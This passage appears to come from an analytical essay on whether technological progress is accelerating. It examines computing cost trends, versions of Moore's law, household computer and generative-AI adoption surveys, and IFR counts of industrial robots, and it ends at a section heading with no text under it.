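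In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched SPEC scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, with prices from price-tracking websites. Two of their four tests involve integers (whole numbers), and two involve floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. In each pair, one test times a single task and the other measures throughput, the number of tasks a machine finishes in a given time. Coyle and Hampton also analysed graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and run most modern AI.

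They calculate their percentages using base-10 logarithms, so their figure of 1.4 per cent a year for the recent fall in CPU costs means a factor of 10 to the power 0.014, or about 3.3 per cent. The table converts their rates into the time the cost of computing took to halve.

| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, integer throughput | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
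| CPU, single integer task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| CPU, floating-point throughput | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| CPU, single floating-point task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Average of the four CPU measures | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPU | No data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

Improvement slowed on every measure. The 21-year halving time exaggerates the CPU slowdown, because results on one of the four tests worsened and pulled the average down. Without that test, the halving time for 2015–22 is closer to eight years. The pandemic and a chip shortage may have raised prices at the end of the period, though Coyle and Hampton note that the slowdown began earlier.

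The engineering explanation for the slowdown is that a pattern called Dennard scaling broke down in about 2004. Until then, smaller transistors used less power, so a chip of a given size used about the same power however many transistors it held. Manufacturers could add transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. After the pattern broke down, clock speeds (the number of steps a chip takes per second) stalled, and chipmakers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Extra cores speed up work that can be divided into parts but do little for a single long task, which is why growth in the throughput test scores slowed less.

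Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet their own CPU estimates show that the halving time had already more than doubled after 2005. The timing also depends on how much weight GPUs receive. Nobody has good figures for the mix of chips in use, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs grew slowly to 5 per cent of the total, the combined cost of computing halved about every 16 years in 2015–22. If GPUs grew to 50 per cent, it halved every 3.6 years, barely slower than in the decade before, so almost all of the slowdown came in 2005.

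### AI chips since 2023

In the newest series, the pace appears to have picked up again, at least for the chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives this rate.

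Within those three years, performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Growth would look very slow if the series ended in mid-2024, and as fast as Gray's yearly doubling after 1985 if it started then. Three years is too short a period to show whether the growth rate is rising, because it covers little more than one change of chip generation.

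A longer comparison gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much computing per dollar. The GB300 went on sale in 2025, so computing per dollar doubled 5.2 times in nine years, or once every 1.7 years.

These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. They also mix two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI used what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it used the cost of having them made, because those companies design chips mainly for their own data centres. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer, and a shift in spending between companies could change the average without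 any change in technology.

The recent growth in AI training has come mostly from higher spending, and only a small part from cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. These estimates are consistent with the chip series, because spending 3.5 times as much on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times the computation.

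### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The simplest measure of speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, but an instruction is not a fixed amount of work, since one may handle far more data than another. Chips also differ in how many instructions they complete per clock tick. Intel's 8088, the chip in the first IBM PC, needed about twelve ticks for an average instruction, while chips twenty years later completed three or more instructions per tick. FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, counts arithmetic on decimals and is a better measure for scientific work and AI.

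MIPS per dollar and FLOPS per dollar can diverge considerably over time. AI Impacts cites work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who used a single collection of CPU prices and found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years. Over 60 years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 800.

A FLOPS figure depends on how many digits each number has. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places, so that old and new chips are comparable. Newer chips often work much faster with shorter and less precise numbers, which AI developers use heavily. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so it includes the gains from hardware built for short numbers, which a 32-bit series leaves out. Both measures are valid, but for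 different purposes.

Benchmarks come closer to measuring what users notice, but different benchmarks still give different results. Nordhaus compared two sets of office tasks on the same 30 machines, all sold within the same eleven months. Performance per dollar was doubling every 1.8 years on one set and every 2.9 years on the other. He asked the publishers why and got no explanation. Benchmark designers also have to replace their tests regularly, partly because manufacturers learn to tune their products to the old ones.

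The gap is wider when measured by the price of a whole computer. US government price indexes, which adjust for the quality of components, fell by roughly a fifth a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computation halved about every 1.4 years. This is partly because the price of a computer also covers components such as screens, cases and disk drives, which do not get cheaper as fast as chips. In 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218.

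Companies that rent computing over the internet pay a cloud price, which depends on competition as well as engineering. Coyle and Hampton found that the quality-adjusted price of two popular Amazon services in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. The decline has been slower since the mid-2010s. A supplier with few rivals can keep the benefit of better chips as profit, so cloud prices can stay flat even while the technology improves.

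Growth can therefore look rapid or modest depending on the measure. The choice of measure has much less effect on whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed after 2005, because improvements in CPU test results, GPU prices and cloud prices all slowed at some point before 2020.

### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Many people would settle the whole question by citing Moore's law. It has had several versions, and the popular one was never Moore's.

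Gordon Moore set out the first version of Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He considered how many components a chip should hold to make each one as cheap as possible. A chip with few components wastes money, because making and packaging it costs nearly the same however many it holds, while a chip with too many is likely to contain a fault. The cheapest number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, to 65,000 components by 1975. He had five data points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

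The forecast was nearly right. Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following decade instead of the predicted ten. Moore, who had by then moved to Intel, explained the causes in a talk, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore 1975). Chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together, these changes increased the number of components per chip by a factor of 640. Reaching 64,000 components took another factor of 100, which Moore attributed to cleverer design of circuits and devices.

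He thought that designers had nearly used up this last source. Without it, growth from 1959 to 1975 would have been 640-fold, a doubling every 1.7 years instead of every year. He therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips.

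According to Moore, the familiar figure of 18 months came from a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds to estimate the growth in performance. Even specialists in measuring computing have mistaken it for Moore's own figure. Gray gave 18 months as Moore's law in his lecture, and Nordhaus wrongly said in his 2007 article that Moore had settled on 18 months when he revised his forecast.

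More recent data show a further slowdown. *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates transistor density from the spacing of features on a chip and finds that it doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, reports that the doubling time had passed three years by the early 2020s. He proposes a new law in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943, so the growth rate falls slightly every year. But his formula lengthens the doubling time by only about a sixth between 1975 and 2022, which is too little to account for an increase from two years to more than three.

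### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law had never been valid. He began with Intel's figures, which gave 2,250 transistors for the company's first microprocessor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000. If the count had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did.

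The two-year version fits much better. From the first chip to the last, the transistor count doubled 14.2 times in 29 years, or once every 2.04 years. Tuomi objects that the pace varied in between. When he plotted all of Intel's processors, the doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 family appeared in the mid-1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The counts then rose sharply, largely because Intel began to put memory on the same chip as the processor. Memory accounted for most of the difference between one 1998 version of its Celeron, which had 7.5 million transistors, and another a few months later, which had 19 million.

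Tuomi also showed that people have a lot of freedom in how they draw the chart. A 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but its sales peaked around 1983. Either date is defensible, and with several years of leeway for each chip, it's easy to arrange the points in a straight line. The management scholar Mollick (2006) likewise found that the admiration for Moore's law seemed "curiously out of place" given its actual performance.

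Tuomi's objection is weaker for prices. He cites studies from before the 1990s in which the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, and says that prices therefore halved every 45 to 32 months. But those are the doubling times for growth of 20 to 30 per cent. A price that falls by 20 per cent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 per cent halves in 23. Both are still slower than 18 months, but the second is close to Moore's two years. His paper also shows a clear acceleration in the decline of quality-adjusted desktop computer prices, which fell by about 18 per cent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 per cent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 per cent from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi acknowledges the acceleration and suggests that easy credit may be part of the reason.

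Ray Kurzweil, who proposed in his law of accelerating returns that the exponential rate itself rises, replied to Tuomi in 2003 that transistor counts were too narrow a focus. In his account, the integrated circuits described by Moore's law are only the fifth in a series of technologies that have made computing cheaper, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each follows an S-curve, and the next takes over as the last one flattens. Kurzweil looks at how much computation a dollar buys across the whole series, and he argues that this growth can be exponential overall even though the doubling time varies from one chip family to another.

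Nordhaus's data support the claim that computing grew exponentially, since price-performance improved quickly for decades before microprocessors existed. GPUs also fit Kurzweil's pattern, because they kept improving at a reasonable pace while CPU progress slowed.

It is a poor defence of acceleration, however. Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* put the doubling time of price-performance at three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966, and one year by 2001. Like Gray's regimes, these figures end in the fastest period on record. Even without further acceleration, doubling every year from 2000 to 2022 would have multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about four million. Coyle and Hampton's CPU figures show a roughly hundredfold gain. Their GPU series, which starts in 2006, rose about seventyfold in 16 years, compared with about 65,000-fold for a yearly doubling.

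### Fast, steady or accelerating

Computing improved extremely fast by every measure. Nordhaus thought the gains since 1945 far exceeded those for any other good or service on record. The price of electricity fell by 6 per cent a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while the price of computer power fell by 47 per cent a year in the six decades after the war.

Growth has been steady only as a rough average. The doubling time in Nordhaus's series was about a year and a half from 1945 to 2006, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years for recent AI chips. A doubling every two years is a reasonable single figure for the long run. But the doubling time for a single decade ranged from less than a year to more than three years in Nordhaus's data, and for CPUs it later became much longer. Nobody has found a mechanism that would hold the rate constant. Chipmakers have also needed a growing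 research effort to keep density rising, so it is risky to assume that the trend will continue on its own.

The growth of computing accelerated twice, first in the 1940s, when the change from mechanical to electronic calculation broke with the earlier trend, and again in the mid-1980s. A law of acceleration would also require the most recent doubling times to be the shortest. The shortest doubling time in Nordhaus's record is for 1985–95, and no later series has matched it over a comparable period, though the Blackwell chips came close for about a year and a half.

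## Household surveys of computer ownership

Cheaper computing changes daily life only if people get computers. Since 1984, the US government has asked households whether they have one, providing a long record of diffusion, the spread of an invention among its potential users. The share of households that own a computer cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### Two surveys and several definitions

The longest series comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which covered about 50,000 households in 2000. In 1984, 8.2 per cent of households had a computer, according to UPI's *U.S. Census Bureau tracks Americans' computer use through 3 decades* (2014). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports that 59 per cent of the adults who used a computer at home that year were still learning to use one. *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans* reported that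 ownership reached 42 per cent in December 1998 and 51 per cent in August 2000. It was 79 per cent in both 2012 and 2015.

The Census Bureau's much larger American Community Survey has included questions about computers since 2013. It put household computer ownership at 89 per cent in 2016. The bureau's *Selected Social Characteristics in the United States*, which uses data from the same survey, put it at 96.6 per cent in 2024.

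Writers often join the CPS and ACS series to show computer ownership rising from 8 per cent of households to nearly all of them. The joined series jumps ten points between 2015 and 2016, where the CPS data end and the ACS data begin. Martin (2021) explains in *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* that the ACS has always counted a smartphone as a computer, while the CPS counted only desktops, laptops and tablets until 2015 and then added smartphones.

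Smartphones can't fully explain the difference, because the CPS figure of 79 per cent for 2015 already includes them. In 2017 both surveys included smartphones, but ownership was 75 per cent in the CPS and 91 per cent in the ACS. Martin attributes such differences to how the Bureau words its questions, collects the answers and weights them. The CPS figure also fell by four points between 2015 and 2017, though it is unlikely that millions of households got rid of every computer and smartphone they had.

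### Fitting curves to 1984 and 2000

Household computer ownership rose from 8.2 per cent in 1984 to 51 per cent in 2000, a 6.2-fold increase in 16 years. If a forecaster in 2000 had fitted an exponential curve to only those two figures, it would have doubled about every six years and passed 100 per cent in 2006, which is impossible.

If computer ownership follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio of households with a computer to households without one grows exponentially. The ratio rose from 0.089 (8.2/91.8) in 1984 to 1.04 (51/49) in 2000, or about 16.6 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have grown tenfold by 2015, to 10.4, which corresponds to 91 per cent of households (10.4/11.4). The CPS found 79 per cent in 2015.

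The forecaster could have tried to choose between the curves by checking them against the December 1998 survey, which measured ownership at 42 per cent. The exponential gives 42 per cent for that month and the logistic gives 45, so the check would have favoured the exponential, which was about to fail completely.

The logistic curve did much better, but its ceiling was an assumption. A logistic curve can pass through both data points with any ceiling above 51 per cent. It predicts 59 per cent for 2012 with a ceiling of 60 per cent, 78 per cent with a ceiling of 85 per cent, and 87 per cent with a ceiling of 100 per cent. The measured figure was 79 per cent. A ceiling of 85 per cent would have been an excellent guess, but the two data points give no reason to prefer it to any other ceiling between 51 per cent and the maximum possible, 100 per cent.

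Whether the forecast was right also depends on what counts as a computer. The ACS reports desktops and laptops separately from the wider category that includes smartphones. The 2013 figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Demographics of Handheld-Only Households* (2014), the 2016 and 2018 figures from Martin and the U.S. Census Bureau, and the 2021 figures from the Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2024).

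| Year | Logistic forecast, ceiling 100% | Desktop or laptop | Any computer, including smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 88% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| 2016 | 92% | 77% | 89% |
| 2018 | 94% | 77.5% | 91.8% |
| 2021 | 96% | 81% | 95% |

The forecast is 10 to 17 percentage points too high for ownership of desktops and laptops. For ownership of any computer, including phones, it is within five points in 2013 and about one point by 2021. This closer match is luck, because the curve was fitted to household computer ownership in 1984 and 2000 and contains no information about phones.

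The wider definition, which includes phones, is still reasonable for measuring how many homes contain a powerful computer. According to UPI, a 2014 iPhone had about 16,000 times the memory of a Commodore 64, the most popular home computer of 1984. However, the definition is unsuitable for measuring how many people can comfortably write a long job application at home.

Internet use is a useful comparison because the survey question isn't tied to one device, so people who moved from a desktop to a phone still counted as users. The Pew Research Center found 52 per cent of American adults online in 2000 and 79 per cent in 2011. A logistic curve through those points with a ceiling of 100 per cent predicts 95 per cent for 2026, and the measured figure is 97. The same assumption about the ceiling failed for desktops. Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he set the ceiling for internet use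 too low, at 72 per cent.

An S-curve also does not account for people who stop using a technology. Demo Memo (2022), a blog on consumer trends, cites CPS data showing that the share of Americans aged three and over who used a desktop fell from 45 per cent in 2011 to 28 per cent in 2021. Laptop use rose only from 43 to 49 per cent, while smartphone use rose from 27 to 70. In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), a survey of adult citizens in May 2026, 43 per cent currently used a desktop and 50 per cent had used one but stopped. YouGov left out children and asked a different question, so its higher figure for current use does not show that desktop use has risen since 2021.

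### Who still has no computer

Almost all households in the United States own a computer if any device, including a smartphone, counts as one. In 2024, only about 4.5 million of 133 million households had none. Axios' *Smartphones run this town* (2026), citing the American Community Survey, reports that 93 per cent of households had a smartphone that year and that a growing share had no other computer.

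Digitunity, an organisation that campaigns for wider computer ownership, reports in *The United States' Computer Ownership Gap Persists* that 17.7 million households, or 13.3 per cent, had either no device or only a smartphone in 2024. The share was 22.8 per cent in Mississippi and 7.5 per cent in Utah. The national number had fallen by only about 212,000, or 1.2 per cent, since 2021. These figures exclude households with a tablet, so the share without a desktop or laptop must have been somewhat higher. In 2021 that share was 19 per cent.

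Martin's figures for 2018 show how unevenly the traditional computer had spread.

| Households in 2018 | Desktop or laptop | Any computer |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 51% | 77% |
| Income $150,000 or more | 96% | 99% |
| Householder under 35 | 80% | 98% |
| Householder 65 or over | 67% | 80% |
| Householder without a high school diploma | 45% | 75% |
| Householder with a bachelor's degree or higher | 93% | 98% |

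Smartphones narrowed some of these gaps and reversed one. Households with a Hispanic householder were 13 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white households to have a desktop or laptop, but 5 percentage points more likely to have a smartphone.

These differences help explain why one logistic curve fitted badly. Nearly nine in ten families with incomes of $75,000 or more already had a computer in 2000, compared with nearly three in ten below $25,000. Richer families were close to their ceiling, while poorer ones were early on their own curve, which may have had a much lower ceiling. The national figure averages the two groups. A forecaster who projected it forward in effect assumed that poor households would eventually buy computers as rich ones had, but many bought a phone instead.

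Outside the rich countries, most households have never had a desktop or laptop. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, doesn't count smartphones as computers. Its report *Measuring digital development* (2020) estimates that 47 per cent of the world's households had a computer in 2019, while 57 per cent had internet access at home. The share with a computer was 63 per cent in cities and 25 per cent in the countryside. In Africa, it was 17 per cent in cities and 2 per cent in the countryside.

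The ITU at first expected 49.7 per cent of households to have a computer in 2019, only about a point more than the year before. eTrade for all attributes this slow growth to smartphones, which let people in many countries get online at home without a computer. National figures vary widely. Africa Check's *How many people have access to a computer in the different countries* lists 70 per cent of households in Egypt, 9 per cent in Kenya and 6 per cent in Nigeria. In Indonesia the share was 18.5 per cent in 2024 (Muhamad, 2025, *Indonesian Households with Computers Remains Low Until 2024*).

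### Does each technology spread faster than the last?

Growth along any single S-curve eventually slows, so people who argue for acceleration usually compare several curves. Popular charts show the telephone taking decades to reach half of American homes, the computer less time, and the smartphone only a few years.

Charts of how quickly a technology spread depend heavily on the start date chosen. Half of American households had a computer by 2000. That was 19 years after the IBM PC, 25 after the Altair kit and 29 after the Kenbak-1. Smartphones passed half of American adults around 2013, six years after the first iPhone but 19 years after IBM sold the Simon, a phone with a touchscreen and email, in 1994. The smartphone therefore appears to have spread about four times as fast as the computer if the counts start with the iPhone and the Altair, but at the same speed if they start with the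 Simon and the IBM PC.

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the beginning of each curve and measure how steeply it climbs after the first survey. The table shows how long each technology takes to go from 10 to 50 per cent on a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, fitted to two surveys. The household figures are from Martin, and the figures for adults are from Pew surveys reported in Demo Memo's *A Decade of Tech Adoption* (2021).

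| Technology | Survey figures | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, households | 8% in 1984, 51% in 2000 | 14 |
| Internet, households | 18% in 1997, 62% in 2007 | 11 |
| Smartphone, adults | 35% in 2011, 85% in 2021 | 9 |
| Tablet, adults | 10% in 2011, 53% in 2021 | 9 |

The newer technologies spread faster, but by much less than the popular charts suggest. The comparison is rough because smartphones are counted per person and computers per household. Fast early adoption is also a poor guide to how widely a technology will eventually be owned. Tablets were in 63 per cent of households in 2018 and 64 per cent in 2021. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 80 per cent of adults had home broadband in 2023 and 78 per cent had it in 2025.

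Television is a serious problem for the claim. Nielsen estimated that 9 per cent of American homes had a set in 1950 and 87 per cent in 1960. By the same calculation, ownership rose from 10 to 50 per cent in about five years, faster than anything in the table. Sets were expensive, and people were buying them more than thirty years before the home computer became common.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. This is the best evidence that diffusion has sped up, because it covers many countries and doesn't rest on a few famous American consumer goods.

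This evidence for acceleration has two weaknesses. First, the lag is still measured from a date of invention, which is often debatable. Second, recent inventions have had less time to show long lags. In data that end in the early 2000s, something invented in 1983 can't show a lag of much more than 20 years, while the steamship could take a century to reach a country and still be counted. Lags would therefore appear to shorten even if adoption had not sped up, although this probably doesn't explain all of the shortening.

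The lag also measures only how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how widely people there use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that lags in poor and rich countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively people used new technologies had widened. The ITU figures fit that pattern, since computers reached Nigeria long ago but only 6 per cent of its households have one.

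### Generative AI on devices people already owned

Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request, appears to have spread the fastest so far. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming report from their survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that 54.6 per cent used it in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, up from 44.6 per cent a year earlier. They put adoption of the personal computer at about 20 per cent three years after the IBM PC's release, and adoption of the internet at about 30 per cent three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

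Generative AI's lead over the computer is too large for a different starting date to remove, but its lead over the internet is less secure. Generative AI reached 55 per cent after five years if counted from 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3, an earlier text generator, to outside developers. The internet had reached 52 per cent of adults in 2000, five years after 1995. But the internet also existed before 1995, and using an earlier date for it would widen the lead again.

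Using the slope avoids this argument. Generative AI adoption rose from 44.6 to 54.6 per cent in a year, which corresponds to taking about five and a half years to go from 10 to 50 per cent. It has therefore spread faster than computers, the internet or smartphones did, and about as fast as television in the 1950s. One year's change is little to base an estimate on, but it does not support the idea that adoption has become steadily faster over seventy years.

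Television's record is also more surprising, since each new viewer's household had to buy a set. By 2025, 91 per cent of American adults had a smartphone and 96 per cent were online, so most could try a chatbot without buying or installing anything, and with hardly any instruction. In 1984, a new computer user had to spend a good deal of money and, in most cases, learn how to work the machine. Comparing the spread of computers with that of chatbots therefore mostly measures the difference between buying equipment and opening a website. It would be fairer to compare chatbots with earlier free services that spread over the same devices.

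Equipment that people already own lowers the cost of adopting software that runs on it, which is a reason to expect software to spread faster. A household robot would still have to spread as television and the computer did, with each household buying one.

The results of AI surveys also depend on what is counted, as with smartphones in surveys of computer ownership. A Pew survey in early 2025 found that 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, far below the figure from Bick and his colleagues, but Pew asked about a single product and included people over 64. Neither figure measures how much people rely on the software, and in Pew's, someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Official statistics are only beginning to cover AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 13* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey, with a sample of about 136,000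 households, that included questions on AI use at work.

Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), using data from its own products, that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Software can spread quickly only where people have the equipment to run it, and ITU (2025) estimates that 2.2 billion people were offline that year.

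## Counts of robots in factories and elsewhere

Robots have spread much more slowly than computers. General Motors put its first Unimate robot to work twenty years before IBM introduced its Personal Computer. Yet in 2024 manufacturers worldwide had only 177 robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 56, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller 2025), the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR is an association of robot makers and research institutes, and its statistics are the main source for the number of robots in the world.

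### What the IFR counts

Müller defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, or directions of movement. A welding arm in a car plant qualifies, but a conveyor belt or a machine that can only place components on circuit boards does not. Self-driving carts that move boxes around a warehouse are service robots. If a cart carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot.

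Robot makers and national associations report how many robots they have installed or shipped. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) review the resulting database in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*. The database covers more than 90 per cent of the global market, but it counts each robot as one unit whatever its size or quality, so an arm that lifts car bodies counts the same as one that picks up phone screens. It is therefore more like the surveys of computer ownership than the measurements of computing power, and does not measure how much more a new robot can do than an old one.

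Nobody counts the robots in use, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) calls the operational stock. Japan's robot association calculates its own figure. For every other country, the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, which assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years. In 2025 factories installed about 603,000 robots and the stock rose by 9 per cent, or about 420,000. The calculation therefore removed roughly 180,000 old robots from the stock, whether or not they still worked.

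A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be a more accurate service life than 12. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003) gives a total of 757,000 robots at the end of 2001 assuming a 12-year life, and 1,020,000, or 35 per cent more, assuming a 15-year life. The assumed life matters less today because more of the robots are new. If installations grow by 10 per cent a year, the longer life adds only about 12 per cent to the total. Even a 12-year life would overcount cheap robots, which Müller expects to last less than five years.

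### Growth from 1982 to 2025

Industry estimates put the number of robots worldwide at about 35,000 in 1982 and 677,000 in 1996. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001), which summarizes a survey by a United Nations commission and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives 743,000 for the end of 1999. The total was 4.66 million in 2024. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million for 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier.

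| Period | Stock at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–96 | 35,000 to 677,000 | 24% | 3.3 years |
| 1996–99 | 677,000 to 743,000 | 3% | 22 years |
| 1999–2025 | 743,000 to 5 million | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| 2018–25 | More than doubled | Just over 10% | Just under 7 years |

The stock of robots grew fastest at the beginning, nearly stopped growing in the late 1990s and then recovered to less than half its early pace. Growth has accelerated somewhat since the turn of the century. The stock was below 2.5 million in 2018, so it had grown by less than 7 per cent a year since 1999, compared with about 10 per cent a year after 2018. But growth averaged 11 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024 and slowed to 9 per cent in 2025.

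The early totals are too high by today's standards, because Japan and South Korea counted all types of industrial robot, including simpler machines that other countries left out. Japan's stock, which peaked at 413,000 in 1997, was so large that this could distort the whole series. If half of Japan's machines would not qualify today, the world totals for 1996 and 1999 should each be about 200,000 lower. Growth from 1982 to 1996 would then be about 20 per cent a year instead of 24, and growth from 1999 to 2025 about 9 per cent instead of 7.6, so growth would still have slowed, but by less.

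Japan also accounts for much of the flat stretch around 2000. Its stock of robots fell to 361,000 by 2001 and recovered only to 450,530 by 2024. In the rest of the world, the stock grew from about 396,000 to 4.2 million over those 23 years, or almost 11 per cent a year. During Japan's boom of the 1980s and early 1990s, according to the 2003 account, it seemed as if "everything that could be robotized was robotized". By 1999 the Japanese car industry had about one robot for every six production workers. Japan seems to have been near the top of its S-curve while other countries were still on the steep part of theirs.

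### Slumps, and growth that depends on China

Annual robot sales have grown unevenly. Manufacturers often put off buying robots when business is bad. World sales passed 80,000 in 1990, fell to about 53,000 in 1993 after a recession, recovered to 82,000 in 1997 and dropped by 15 per cent the next year. They reached a record of almost 99,000 in 2000, but had grown by an average of only about 2 per cent a year since 1990.

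In 2001 world sales fell by 21 per cent, to 78,100. Japan accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the drop, as its sales fell from almost 47,000 to 28,400. Part of Japan's fall may be due to a change in the statistics. According to *2001: EU robot sales reach record levels* (2003), Japan's figure for 2001 was the first to leave out devices such as insertion machines, which put components into circuit boards. The other account from 2003 describes both years as covering all types of robot, but Müller confirms that the Japanese series has a break between 2000 and 2001. Outside Japan and South Korea, sales fell by 3 per cent, though American sales fell by 17 per cent.

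Although the total for 2025 was a record, installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports a fall of 11 per cent in the European Union as a whole. Installations rose by 12 per cent in the United States and by 20 per cent in China, which installed 354,000 robots, 59 per cent of the world total.

The world outside China installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and 249,000 in 2025, an increase of about 1 per cent. From 2019 to 2024, China's stock of robots grew by 21 per cent a year, while the stock elsewhere grew by only about 6 per cent a year. The recent growth in the world total therefore comes mainly from China catching up, helped by a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Demand within China is also erratic. Installations in its food and beverage industry rose by 86 per cent in 2024 and fell by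 37 per cent in 2025.

The IFR does not expect growth in installations to accelerate. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of between 7 and 8 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2025.

### Prices and quality in the 1990s

Robot sales grew slowly in the 1990s even though robots were becoming cheaper and better. With 1990 as 100, the average price had fallen to 56 by 2001, or to 25 after adjusting for quality. American labour costs rose from 100 to 152 over the same period, so relative to labour, a robot of a given quality cost about a sixth of what it had in 1990. An index for the United States alone fell even faster, to a fifth of its 1990 level by 1999.

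The quality-adjusted price of robots halved about every five and a half years, a rapid improvement by the standards of most machinery. But the cost of computing in Nordhaus's data halved roughly once a year over the same period, so it fell by a factor of more than a thousand, compared with four for robots.

The United Nations survey also recorded how the robots themselves changed between 1990 and 2000. The last column below gives each change as a doubling time.

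| Feature | Change, 1990–2000 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | More than 400-fold | 1.2 years |
| Average time between failures | +137% | 8 years |
| Number of bits the processor handles at once | +117% | 9 years |
| Accuracy in repeating a movement | +61% | 15 years |
| Speed | +39% | 21 years |
| Maximum reach | +36% | 23 years |
| Weight it can handle | +26% | 30 years |

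Robots' memory improved at the pace of the computer industry, while their speed, reach and strength improved by 2 to 3 per cent a year. This is evidence that progress in computing does not automatically improve the mechanical performance of the machines that computers control.

The price indexes also reflect improvements in quality, which a count of robots misses. The ratio of 56 to 25 implies that the average robot of 2001 was about 2.2 times as good as one from 1990. Sales measured by capability would therefore have grown 7 or 8 percentage points a year faster than sales measured in units, though robots would still be far behind computers. Jurkat and her colleagues note that the IFR published these indexes only up to 2005, so nobody can use its data to make the same correction for the last twenty years.

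### Why robots did not follow the path of computers

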